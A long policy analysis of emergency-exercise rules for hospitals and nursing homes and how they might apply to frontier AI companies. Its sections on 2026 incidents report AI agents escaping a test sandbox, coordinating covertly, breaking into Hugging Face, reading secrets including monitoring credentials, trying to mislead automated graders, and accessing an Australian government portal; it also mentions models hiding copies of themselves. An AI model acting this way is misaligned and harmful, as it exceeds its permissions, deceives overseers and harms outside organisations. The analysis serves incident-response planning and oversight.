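A hospital that knows an inspector will read its report has a reason to write one, but also a reason to be careful about what it includes. Savoia and colleagues thought the reports varied in quality partly because of concerns that state and federal officials would use them for accountability, which they considered one likely cause. They also listed political concerns, a lack of staff and expertise, and conflicting federal guidance. They did not measure how much any of these factors mattered.

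Hospital managers have raised the same worry. In *Organizational Changes Needed in Disasters and Public Health Emergencies*, an interview study at a major hospital, a board member wanted staff to share lessons openly, without fear of punishment or other consequences for their jobs. The board member was talking about staff and their employers, but a hospital has much the same reason to fear being open with an inspector.

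None of these studies compares the reports hospitals write for inspectors with those they keep private, so the size of the effect is unknown. From this evidence, I think inspection leads hospitals to write more reports, but somewhat less candid ones. That could still be worthwhile where the alternative is no evaluation.

Savoia and colleagues suggested publishing examples of good reports, making the national database easier to search and perhaps paying for quality, though they doubted that the payments would be large enough to matter. In Britain, Boyd and colleagues found that organisations followed up some recommendations locally, but that nobody had tried to compare the reports systematically on a larger scale. A hospital could therefore repeat a mistake that another had already described.

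### What happened to nursing home residents in Hurricane Ian

The most direct evidence on patients comes from Hurricane Ian in September 2022. *Federal inspection timing, not compliance, associated with nursing home post-disaster outcomes* (Festa, Alexovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined 920 nursing homes in the path of the storm's winds and 56,825 of their residents, all aged 65 or over and covered by Medicare. It counted deaths and hospital admissions over 30 days.

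They made two comparisons, both based on the federal inspection of fire safety and emergency preparedness, which CMS calls the Life Safety Code survey. They first compared the 209 homes that had gone without this inspection for at least 16 months, the longest recommended gap, with the 711 inspected more recently. Among the 711, they then compared the 309 homes that inspectors had cited for at least one deficiency with the 402 that had none.

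Such homes may differ in other ways, for example in how ill their residents are. To deal with this, Festa and colleagues used inverse probability of treatment weighting. They estimated how likely each resident was to be in a given group, based on the characteristics of the resident, the home and the area, and gave more weight to residents whose group was unusual for people like them. In its stabilised form, the weight is

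weight = overall share of residents in the group ÷ this resident's estimated probability of being in it

Suppose a fifth of all residents live in homes with lapsed inspections. A resident of one of these homes would count as two residents if her characteristics gave her a 10 percent chance of living in one (0.2 ÷ 0.1), and as half a resident if they gave her a 40 percent chance (0.2 ÷ 0.4). After weighting, the groups should be similar in the characteristics the researchers measured, but they may still differ in others.

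The results are hazard ratios, which compare the rate of an event in two groups over time. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.12 means the rate is 12 percent higher.

| Comparison | Hospital admission (95% interval) | Death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Lapsed inspection against recent inspection | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.24) | 1.02 (0.89 to 1.16) |
| At least one deficiency against none | 0.93 (0.84 to 1.04) | 0.99 (0.86 to 1.15) |

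Residents of homes with lapsed inspections were more likely to go to hospital, but not more likely to die. A home's compliance with the standards made no detectable difference to either outcome.

Festa and colleagues suggest that the visits themselves may help. Managers may keep things in better order when they expect an inspector, and an experienced inspector may give practical advice that never appears in a citation. Both explanations are plausible, but the finding is fragile. The interval for hospital admissions only just excludes 1, and four independent tests would have about a one in five chance of producing at least one significant result by accident. The study is also observational, so a home with a lapsed inspection could differ from its neighbours in ways that the weighting did not adjust for.

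The more important result for the CMS rule is that the study found no difference between compliant and noncompliant homes, but the study does not isolate the effect of exercises, or even of emergency planning. The survey covers more than 200 standards, including many on fire and building safety, and only one of them is the exercise requirement. A home with excellent exercises and a faulty fire door would count as noncompliant, and so would a home that had held no exercises.

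A real benefit might not have shown up for other reasons too. Inspectors miss many faults, so some of the 402 homes without citations probably had serious ones. Homes also have to correct the faults inspectors find, and some of the 309 cited homes would have done so long before the storm. Both problems make the real difference between the two groups smaller. The interval for deaths also includes a rate up to 15 percent higher in noncompliant homes, which would be a substantial harm.

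Still, the same group has found this result twice. *Modernizing federal oversight of nursing home emergency preparedness* (Festa, Alexovitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that compliance also made no difference to deaths or hospital admissions after Hurricane Michael in 2018. After Ian, it made no difference even when the researchers looked at the homes with the worst compliance. If meeting the standards had a large protective effect, one of these studies would probably have detected it.

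Part of the explanation may be that the standards measure the wrong things. They are pass/fail, so a barely adequate plan counts the same as an excellent one. They also mostly cover preparations made before a disaster, such as written plans. Festa and colleagues point out that no benchmark exists for how a home should change its staffing once the disaster starts. Exercises are the only part of the rule that could test this, but inspectors check only that an exercise took place.

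The grading of citations has a similar weakness. Festa and colleagues cite an earlier paper by their group, *Evaluating the Applicability of Federal Regulatory Metrics for Nursing Home Fire Safety* (2025), which found that inspectors give almost all fire-safety and preparedness deficiencies a similar, low grade. The grading scale comes from the ordinary health inspection, in which inspectors can watch staff care for residents, and it works less well for a disaster that has not happened. A home with several citations therefore learns little about which to fix first, and the penalties hardly differ from one citation to another.

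More frequent inspections would not necessarily solve the problem. The 2026 paper cites evidence that when nursing homes can predict an inspection, they improve and then slip back. More than a quarter of American nursing homes were also overdue for an inspection because the states did not have enough inspectors.

### The deaths after Irma and Ida

Hurricane Irma reached Florida on September 10, 2017, and knocked out power to the air conditioning at the Rehabilitation Center at Hollywood Hills, a nursing home near Miami. Twelve residents died, many of them mainly from the heat. The deaths show that losing air conditioning can kill residents even when a storm leaves the building otherwise unaffected. They are not evidence that the CMS rule failed, because providers did not have to comply with it until two months after the storm.

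Skarha, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, examined whether this was an isolated case. They compared residents of 299 Florida nursing homes that lost power with residents of 292 that did not, a total of 54,095 people. Residents of homes that lost power had 25 percent higher odds of dying within seven days and 12 percent higher odds within 30 days. They excluded the 85 homes that evacuated because they did not know whether the places that took in the residents had power.

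In the power-loss study, losing power raised the odds of death within 30 days by 12 percent. The Ian study had a similar number of residents and could not rule out an effect of about that size for noncompliance, so its failure to find one does not prove that compliance has no benefit.

An exercise might have revealed the danger at Hollywood Hills if someone had asked how hot the building would get after a day without air conditioning, but it could not have supplied power. Florida addressed that problem by requiring nursing homes to have an emergency power source and enough fuel to run the air conditioning for at least 96 hours. The requirement was initially estimated to cost the industry $121 million over five years. In interviews that Skarha and colleagues cite, administrators who had complied said the generators had kept residents safe.

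Evacuation also carries risks. Peterson, Dosa and D'Antonio (2020), in *Vulnerable Older Adults in Disasters*, note that in the Gulf Coast hurricanes of 2005 to 2008, moving nursing home residents was itself associated with illness and death. Festa and colleagues found that rural residents who evacuated in Hurricanes Michael and Ian died at more than twice the rate of evacuees from other areas. A home that practises only how to evacuate may get better at something it should sometimes avoid. Deciding whether to evacuate is harder to rehearse. Practising that decision requires a tabletop exercise with the people who would be involved in it and a scenario in which the answer is not obvious.

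The rule had been in force for almost four years when the seven Louisiana homes crowded their residents into one warehouse for Hurricane Ida. Skarha and colleagues count 12 deaths among those residents, while state officials confirmed five at the site. The counts may differ because the researchers and officials attributed different deaths to the evacuation.

Any one of the seven could have run a drill, loaded its residents onto buses and recorded a success. The overcrowding would have become obvious only if all seven had practised together, or if somebody had compared the total number of residents with the space available. Community exercises matter partly because they can reveal problems that separate drills miss.

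Ajibade, Sethi and colleagues (2025) give a more favourable account in *The Need to Incorporate Post-Acute Care Entities*. They write that planning under the rule led some facilities to stock a full week of supplies and fuel during Hurricanes Florence and Michael in 2018, which is an improvement on the plans that HHS OIG criticised in 2012. But this concerns planning more than exercises, and the paper gives no figures on whether residents of those facilities fared better.

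### COVID-19

The pandemic tested every provider at once, but exercises represent that kind of emergency badly. An exercise lasts a few hours or perhaps a day, and the pandemic went on for years. Reports on H1N1 had already described staff who were unclear about when their ordinary jobs ended and their emergency roles began. Savoia and colleagues thought this was partly because of the length of the response.

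*Strengthening resilience in nursing homes* (Abahussain, Nambisan and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that nursing homes held less than 1 percent of the American population but accounted for 40 percent of COVID-19 deaths. The homes had been under the rule for more than two years when the pandemic began. The toll shows that having plans was nowhere near enough, but it does not show that the plans were useless, because the residents' age and frailty explain much of it.

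Abahussain and colleagues tested whether nursing homes that complied better with emergency preparedness rules had fewer cases and deaths among residents. They used the citations of 14,754 homes between 2017 and 2021, and adjusted for region, size and type of ownership. Each additional deficiency was associated with an increase of 0.06 percent in cases and 0.01 percent in deaths. If these are percentage points, as the method suggests, a home with 100 residents and ten more deficiencies than a similar home would have had 0.6 more cases and 0.1 more deaths.

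Unlike the Ian study, this one counts only emergency preparedness citations, so it is more relevant. Its result is in the direction CMS would hope for, but the effect is tiny and could easily have another cause. A badly run or understaffed home may both receive citations and control infections poorly. The study period also includes almost two years of the pandemic, so inspectors may have written some citations after an outbreak. The paper reports an average of 1.41 deficiencies per home, but its own totals imply 1.93.

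*Relation between pre-existing quality management measures and prevention and containment of COVID-19* covered 159 nursing homes in Tuscany and found a statistically significant association with outbreaks for only three of 12 quality measures. The measures concerned general management, not exercises. Managers of the homes also said that none of the measures was particularly good at revealing problems in containing an outbreak.

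Some successes during the pandemic involved improvisation. Ajibade and colleagues describe how Montefiore, a New York hospital system, added nursing and rehabilitation facilities to its network and changed their admission rules so they could take recovering patients. Connecticut opened facilities solely for COVID-19 patients in vacated nursing homes. Earlier exercises may have helped people improvise, since those who have practised together know whom to call. Nobody seems to have checked whether organisations that had held more exercises improvised better.

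### Hospitals before and after 2017

No published study appears to compare how hospitals responded to emergencies before and after November 2017. According to Festa and colleagues, the assumption that compliance protects nursing home residents also went untested for most of the decade after CMS adopted the standards. The nursing home results are only a rough guide to hospitals, which are larger, better staffed and mostly inspected by accreditors.

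The comparison would be difficult to make because CMS applied the rule to almost every hospital on the same day, leaving no obvious group of exempt hospitals to compare against. Disasters also vary so much that a better result in 2018 than in 2012 might only reflect a weaker storm. COVID-19 then arrived before many hospitals had completed three years of exercises under the rule.

Researchers could still test whether the exercises help patients. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission already had to hold exercises before 2017, while many others started holding them, or held them more often, under the new rule. If exercises help patients, the gap in outcomes between the two groups after comparable disasters should have narrowed once the rule applied to both. Researchers could measure those outcomes with Medicare's records of deaths and admissions, as they did for Hurricane Ian.

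A more direct study would use the dates and types of the exercises, which hospitals must keep on record for inspectors. Among hospitals hit by the same storm, researchers could compare those that had recently practised for a storm with those that had spent the year on tabletop exercises about something else.

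## Do frontier AI companies have to run emergency exercises now?

As of early October 2026, no American or European law appears to require frontier AI companies to run emergency exercises. Three American states have passed laws that make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois will add yearly outside audits from 2028. Some companies may run exercises anyway. OpenAI says it does, but it has published too little about them for outsiders to judge them. Its handling of two incidents in 2026 suggests that its staff would have benefited from more practice.

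### What California requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an archive copy of the full law.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. The framework must cover ten topics, including "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The law does not specify what the response should include, who should lead it or whether anybody should practise it.

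A company could still bind itself to run exercises by promising them in its framework. The law requires it to comply with that framework, so skipping a promised yearly exercise would break the law and could bring civil penalties. The company could also delete the promise, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious lawyer would probably advise leaving exercises out, because promising them creates a legal risk that omitting them does not.

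Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But the definition of an incident is narrow and would exclude many near misses. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

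The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised, combined summary of them each year. Other companies might learn from the summary that a developer had lost control of a model, but probably not how its staff responded.

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two more laws, both about outside assessors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A California State Senate press release from the bill's author describes the framework as voluntary. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to the trade news site CIO Dive. These laws may improve checks on the models, but they do little to test the people who would have to respond if a model caused harm.

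### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to establish and publish safety protocols, according to the law-firm summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The legislature passed it in June 2025, but the governor negotiated changes that became law only in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version drops the third-party audits of earlier drafts and keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text quoted by IRMI, an insurance information service. California's law lists the same four items, and neither list includes how the company responded or what it has changed since.

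Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

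| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with the framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The published summaries of the New York and Illinois laws do not mention exercises either. The Illinois audit checks compliance, so an auditor would have a clear reason to ask about exercises only if the company had promised them in its framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will operate their most advanced models in all of them. If that is right, the national standard for AI companies resembles the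 federal rules for nursing homes before the hurricanes of 2005, in that both require written plans and outside checks, but the nursing homes also had to hold drills.

### Europe and the federal government

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The evaluations include adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. This can show that a model is dangerous, but not whether staff would know whom to call in an emergency. Neither the Act nor the code appears to require regular emergency exercises.

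The European reporting duty may also have a gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty may not cover the model that carried out most of that attack, a model OpenAI used only internally.

President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that expanded federal oversight of advanced AI and asked for a month's access to new models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). On September 29, he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

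Under the accord, each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole system. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method.

A company could use an exercise to check whether its controls are "operating as intended", in the accord's words (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). For example, the internal team could send a harmless false alarm through the monitoring system and time the response. But a company could also meet this commitment by reviewing documents. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on best practices, and could add exercises then.

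### What the companies have promised and done

In December 2023, OpenAI promised yearly safety drills in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly committed the company to exercises on scenarios such as a security breach involving its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both companies have since revised these policies, and the promises alone don't show that either company held a drill.

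The best recent evidence is one statement from an OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by Curi (2026) in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". In HSEEP terms, these sound like tabletop exercises. The spokesperson did not say when OpenAI held them, who took part or what the company changed as a result. Anthropic declined to comment.

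Curi's main subject was a different kind of planning, in which executives at several AI companies are preparing for the political reaction to a catastrophic event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. They plan for worst-case scenarios, but focus mainly on educating members of Congress and shaping the laws that might follow. This planning is understandable, since many insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months, but it would do little to help an engineer stop the attack.

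Government exercises are better documented. In 2024 the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with officials and technology companies. The agency used them to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and government should share information about such incidents. Participation was voluntary. The playbook gives general procedures, so it doesn't show how well any one company did.

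### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models as agents that could carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 gives most of the dates.

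| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to the evaluation, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | After a shared service fails, responders open a security incident and take the service offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
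| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a breach |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | A new alert leads responders to start stopping the evaluation |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
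| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family of models |

OpenAI therefore told Hugging Face nine days after the attack began. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the delay at roughly ten days. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

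### What an exercise could have rehearsed

The June 27 decision would make a good tabletop exercise. A facilitator could give the on-call staff an ambiguous alert and ask who has the authority to stop an evaluation, and how worried that person would need to be to do so. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Even a better decision that day might not have been enough. Responders did take the affected service offline on July 5 and fixed the weaknesses they had found, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the evaluations resuming. At that point, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the agents had been cooperating or how much this mattered, although an internal team had seen signs of the cooperation in May. An exercise that included both researchers and security staff might have shown that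 such warnings were not reaching the right people.

Speed is easier to test. On July 19 the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause suspicious activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of being paged. It could find out whether they can manage this by running an unannounced drill at a weekend. (July 19 was a Sunday.)

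Finding every copy of a model is also hard. OpenAI's teams reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the family of models, but somebody found another version six days later. In a functional exercise, the company could pick a harmless model, order staff to shut it down everywhere and count how many copies they missed.

Contact with other companies was the remaining weak point. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack. They had been in touch three days earlier without making the connection. It is unclear whether they had enough evidence by then, but a joint exercise would at least have given the investigators each other's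 names and some idea of what to ask.

An exercise could not have fixed the unknown software flaws that let the agents out. Its designers might not have thought of this scenario either, since OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. An exercise in early 2026 might well have been about stolen model weights instead. But staff would still have practised deciding who can stop an evaluation and whom to tell, which they need to know in almost any emergency. After-action reports describe similar confusion over roles in the responses to hurricanes and to H1N1.

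All this is hindsight, and nobody can show that an exercise would have prevented the attack. OpenAI has not said whether the exercises its spokesperson described began before July. If they did, the exercises either missed these weaknesses or did not lead to adequate fixes.

### What OpenAI published afterwards

OpenAI has published far more about this emergency than the Medicare rule would require of a hospital. Its report is 37 pages long, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates leave out the warnings in May and June and everything OpenAI did after Hugging Face announced the breach, so OpenAI's own account is the main evidence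 for most of its response.

OpenAI plans to define which warning signs staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who can pause work, isolate systems or notify outsiders. These changes address the failures in the timeline fairly directly. OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked this claim.

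The report does not meet HSEEP's standard for an improvement plan. The section on incident response sets no deadlines and does not name a person responsible for each change. OpenAI also plans more automated attacks on its own systems to find weaknesses, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. It does not mention a drill to test whether staff can follow the new procedures.

### The Australian Medicare portal

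On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal of Australia's Medicare, a public health insurance scheme unrelated to the American programme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks after it happened.

Most of the delay came in the six weeks or more before OpenAI found out. Exercises would probably not have shortened that period much unless they tested detection, for example by planting harmless signs of an intrusion in the records and seeing whether staff noticed them. OpenAI also could not count on the victim to raise the alarm. *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'*, an article from the conservative news site The Western Journal, reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, indicated in testimony that Australian officials would probably never have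 known without the company's disclosure. It also reports that OpenAI's models tried to get into the databases of at least three other government agencies.

The second delay, between learning of the access and reporting it, lasted at least ten days, although OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the day it found the link. OpenAI may have needed time to establish what the agent had seen, and a foreign government will soon ignore a company that alerts it to every suspicion. OpenAI could have used a tabletop exercise to decide in advance whom to call in a foreign government, who approves the call and how certain the company needs to be first.

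State reporting deadlines might not have helped, even if all three laws had been in force. No deaths or injuries are known from either incident, so under California's definition OpenAI would have had to report only if a model had deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI found that models in the Hugging Face incident had tried to mislead automated graders, so it is arguable whether that incident would have qualified. No similar attempt is known in the Medicare incident. California's normal 15-day report goes to the state's emergency office, so even a company that met the deadline would not necessarily have told Hugging Face or the Australian government.

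## Which parts of the hospital rule could be applied to AI companies?

The hospital rule's core requirements to practise twice a year, analyse what happened and fix the plan would suit AI companies fairly well. CMS's enforcement method would not, because no customer has as much power over an AI company as Medicare has over a hospital. The exemption for real events would probably do harm. But there are so few frontier AI companies that outsiders could watch their exercises, which CMS could never do for thousands of hospitals.

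### What could replace Medicare's money

The US government buys AI as well as health care, so it could require emergency exercises in its contracts. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* makes a similar suggestion, that buyers, particularly in defence, demand a "stand-down drill" before giving AI agents access to their systems. The drill checks that agents working as a team lose their access and stop all activity when someone tells them to stop.

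Agencies could probably require emergency exercises in their contracts with AI companies without a new law. But a contract normally covers the product the buyer uses, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. Most AI companies could also give up a government contract more easily than a hospital could give up Medicare.

A licence would be much stronger. Anthropic has asked Congress to let the government block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks, according to Quartz (2026). A regulator with that power could hold back a company's next model until the company ran the exercise it had missed. This would be easier to use than the threat to end a hospital's Medicare agreement, because customers could keep using the old model. But delaying a model would still be a heavy penalty for a late tabletop exercise, and it would not affect models used only inside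 the company unless the licence covered those too.

An ordinary law with fines looks like the best fit for AI companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers as organisations, not particular models or uses. That approach suits exercises because they test an organisation's arrangements, such as who is on call, who can stop a model and who tells the victim.

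Two bills introduced in July 2026 could accommodate a duty to run exercises. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, and could presumably make exercises one of them. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their models, but does not require them to practise using it.

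The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $2 million a day, an intermediate penalty of the kind CMS seems to lack for hospitals. A company at the bill's threshold of $500 million in yearly AI revenue could owe $60 million for a month's violation, or 12 percent of that revenue. The same fine would be only 0.12 percent of revenue for a company a hundred times larger, so setting fines as a percentage of revenue might work better. The bill would also excuse minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days, and a late exercise might well count as one.

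Neither bill is close to becoming law. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* reports that AI companies do not expect new regulation to pass under current conditions. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate shutdown bill on September 16. Contract terms may therefore be the only tool the federal government has for some time.

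### A dozen companies instead of thousands of hospitals

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with published safety policies, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. If each of the 12 developers held two exercises a year, a regulator would have 24 to observe. If each exercise took five observers ten working days each, including preparation and the report, the regulator would need 1,200 working days a year, or five or six full-time staff. Doing the same for the 4,417 hospitals in CMS's data would take about 2,000 people.

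The small number of frontier AI companies would also cause problems. A citation rate for five companies would mean little, and a regulator could hardly keep a company anonymous when publishing lessons from a widely reported attack.

The companies also differ in what they can do in an emergency. A company that runs its models on servers it controls can switch them off, but one that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so it would have to practise other responses, such as warning users and distributing a fix. An AI regulator could write two or three versions of the duty, as CMS did for different types of provider.

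### Hazards without a flood map

A hospital can base its risk assessment on flood maps and local tornado history. AI companies have only a few years of incidents to learn from, and experts disagree about what those incidents mean. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, and no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

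Companies can still work out plausible scenarios. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a safety engineering method that traces how failures of control could lead to harm. It suggests that companies share the resulting scenarios with government bodies, which could use them in response plans and tabletop exercises.

Other fields also face unfamiliar threats. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare without knowing exactly what will happen or when. The hospital rule's all-hazards approach rests on much the same idea.

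This part of the hospital rule may work less well for AI, because some emergencies call for different kinds of response. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidental loss of control from cases where a system deliberately works against its operators. For accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to intervene, he recommends automatic cut-offs like those that halt a stock market or shut down a reactor. For an adversarial system, he recommends planned steps of increasing severity, because the system may adapt to each one. A company that has practised only for accidents would not know whether it could deal with a model that hides copies of itself, so its exercises should cover both kinds of emergency over time.

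### Who would take part

A hospital's "community" in a community-based exercise is mostly its neighbours. CMS (2021) encourages hospitals to work with healthcare coalitions but does not specify how much they must take part. An AI company's community would be the organisations that its models can reach or that could help stop them: cloud providers, large customers, platforms such as Hugging Face, and government cybersecurity agencies.

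Turnout at voluntary exercises suggests that many of these organisations would attend. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reports that the first of the two federal tabletop exercises in 2024 drew more than 50 experts for four hours. On April 27, 2026, 14 senior cybersecurity executives attended an exercise at the Pentagon, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). They considered how AI agents could help fend off cyberattacks during an imaginary crisis in the Indo-Pacific. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) lists Google, OpenAI and Microsoft among the participants.

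Governments have also held exercises without the companies. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. None of these exercises appears to have tested whether a developer could stop its own model.

AI companies may not want to show competitors their weak points. A neutral organiser could write the scenario and keep each company's results separate, much as a healthcare coalition can write one scenario for many hospitals. If a company could not find a partner, the regulator could supply one, so an AI rule would not need the hospital rule's fallback for hospitals with no accessible community exercise.

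### Who would judge, and by what standard

When CMS wrote its rule, the Joint Commission already inspected most hospitals and required exercises. Nobody has a comparable role in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a proposed framework under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would test models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a company could release one if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would have force only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to test models on time. The framework also assumes that a private assessment industry will form from scratch. The Institute thinks government assessment could be faster, since there are roughly five labs to cover.

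The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private organisations to assess the very largest developers. Unusually, an assessor could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate protection. It could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction that the developer failed to make. Assessors would therefore have a strong reason to put the problems they find in writing. Congress should also let the regulator send assessors in at short notice, a power that CMS lacked over hospital accreditors during COVID-19.

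The assessors could use HSEEP as it stands to plan and evaluate exercises. Defining a good response to an AI incident is harder. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a four-stage framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: prepare, monitor and analyse, execute, and recover and follow up. Companies would define in advance which events trigger a response and write a playbook that gives each person a role. But according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, existing models of incident response still do not fit the particular risks of frontier AI.

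The companies' own policies have not filled the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's escalation procedures at 50 percent. Anthropic's policy at the time included little about what the company would do in particular emergencies and nothing about sharing information with outsiders during one.

A regulator would therefore have to require exercises before the profession had agreed on what to practise. It could leave the content of the plan fairly open but strictly require companies to correct the faults they found.

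### Why the real-event exemption fits badly

Under the hospital wording, OpenAI could have used the July attack on Hugging Face to skip its next main exercise. It would then have skipped the exercise just after changing its procedures, when it most needed to test the new ones. A company that runs large numbers of agents might also activate its emergency plan every few months and never have to hold a main exercise. Companies have good reason not to hold a drill during a real emergency, but they could postpone it briefly instead of skipping it.

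### The clause rewritten

The table compares the hospital duty, as ASPR TRACIE reproduces it, with a hypothetical version for AI companies. The hypothetical version does not come from any bill, and its deadlines are only illustrations.

| Part of 482.15(d)(2) | Duty on a hospital | Hypothetical duty on an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Test the emergency plan twice per year | Test the incident response plan twice per year, with four to eight months between exercises. Cover internal models as well as released ones |
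| (i) Main exercise | Join a full-scale community-based exercise every year | Run a functional exercise every year with at least one outside company and one government body. An independent evaluator approves the scenario and observes |
| (i)(A) Fallback | Run a functional exercise alone if no community exercise is accessible | Ask the regulator to supply a partner if none is available |
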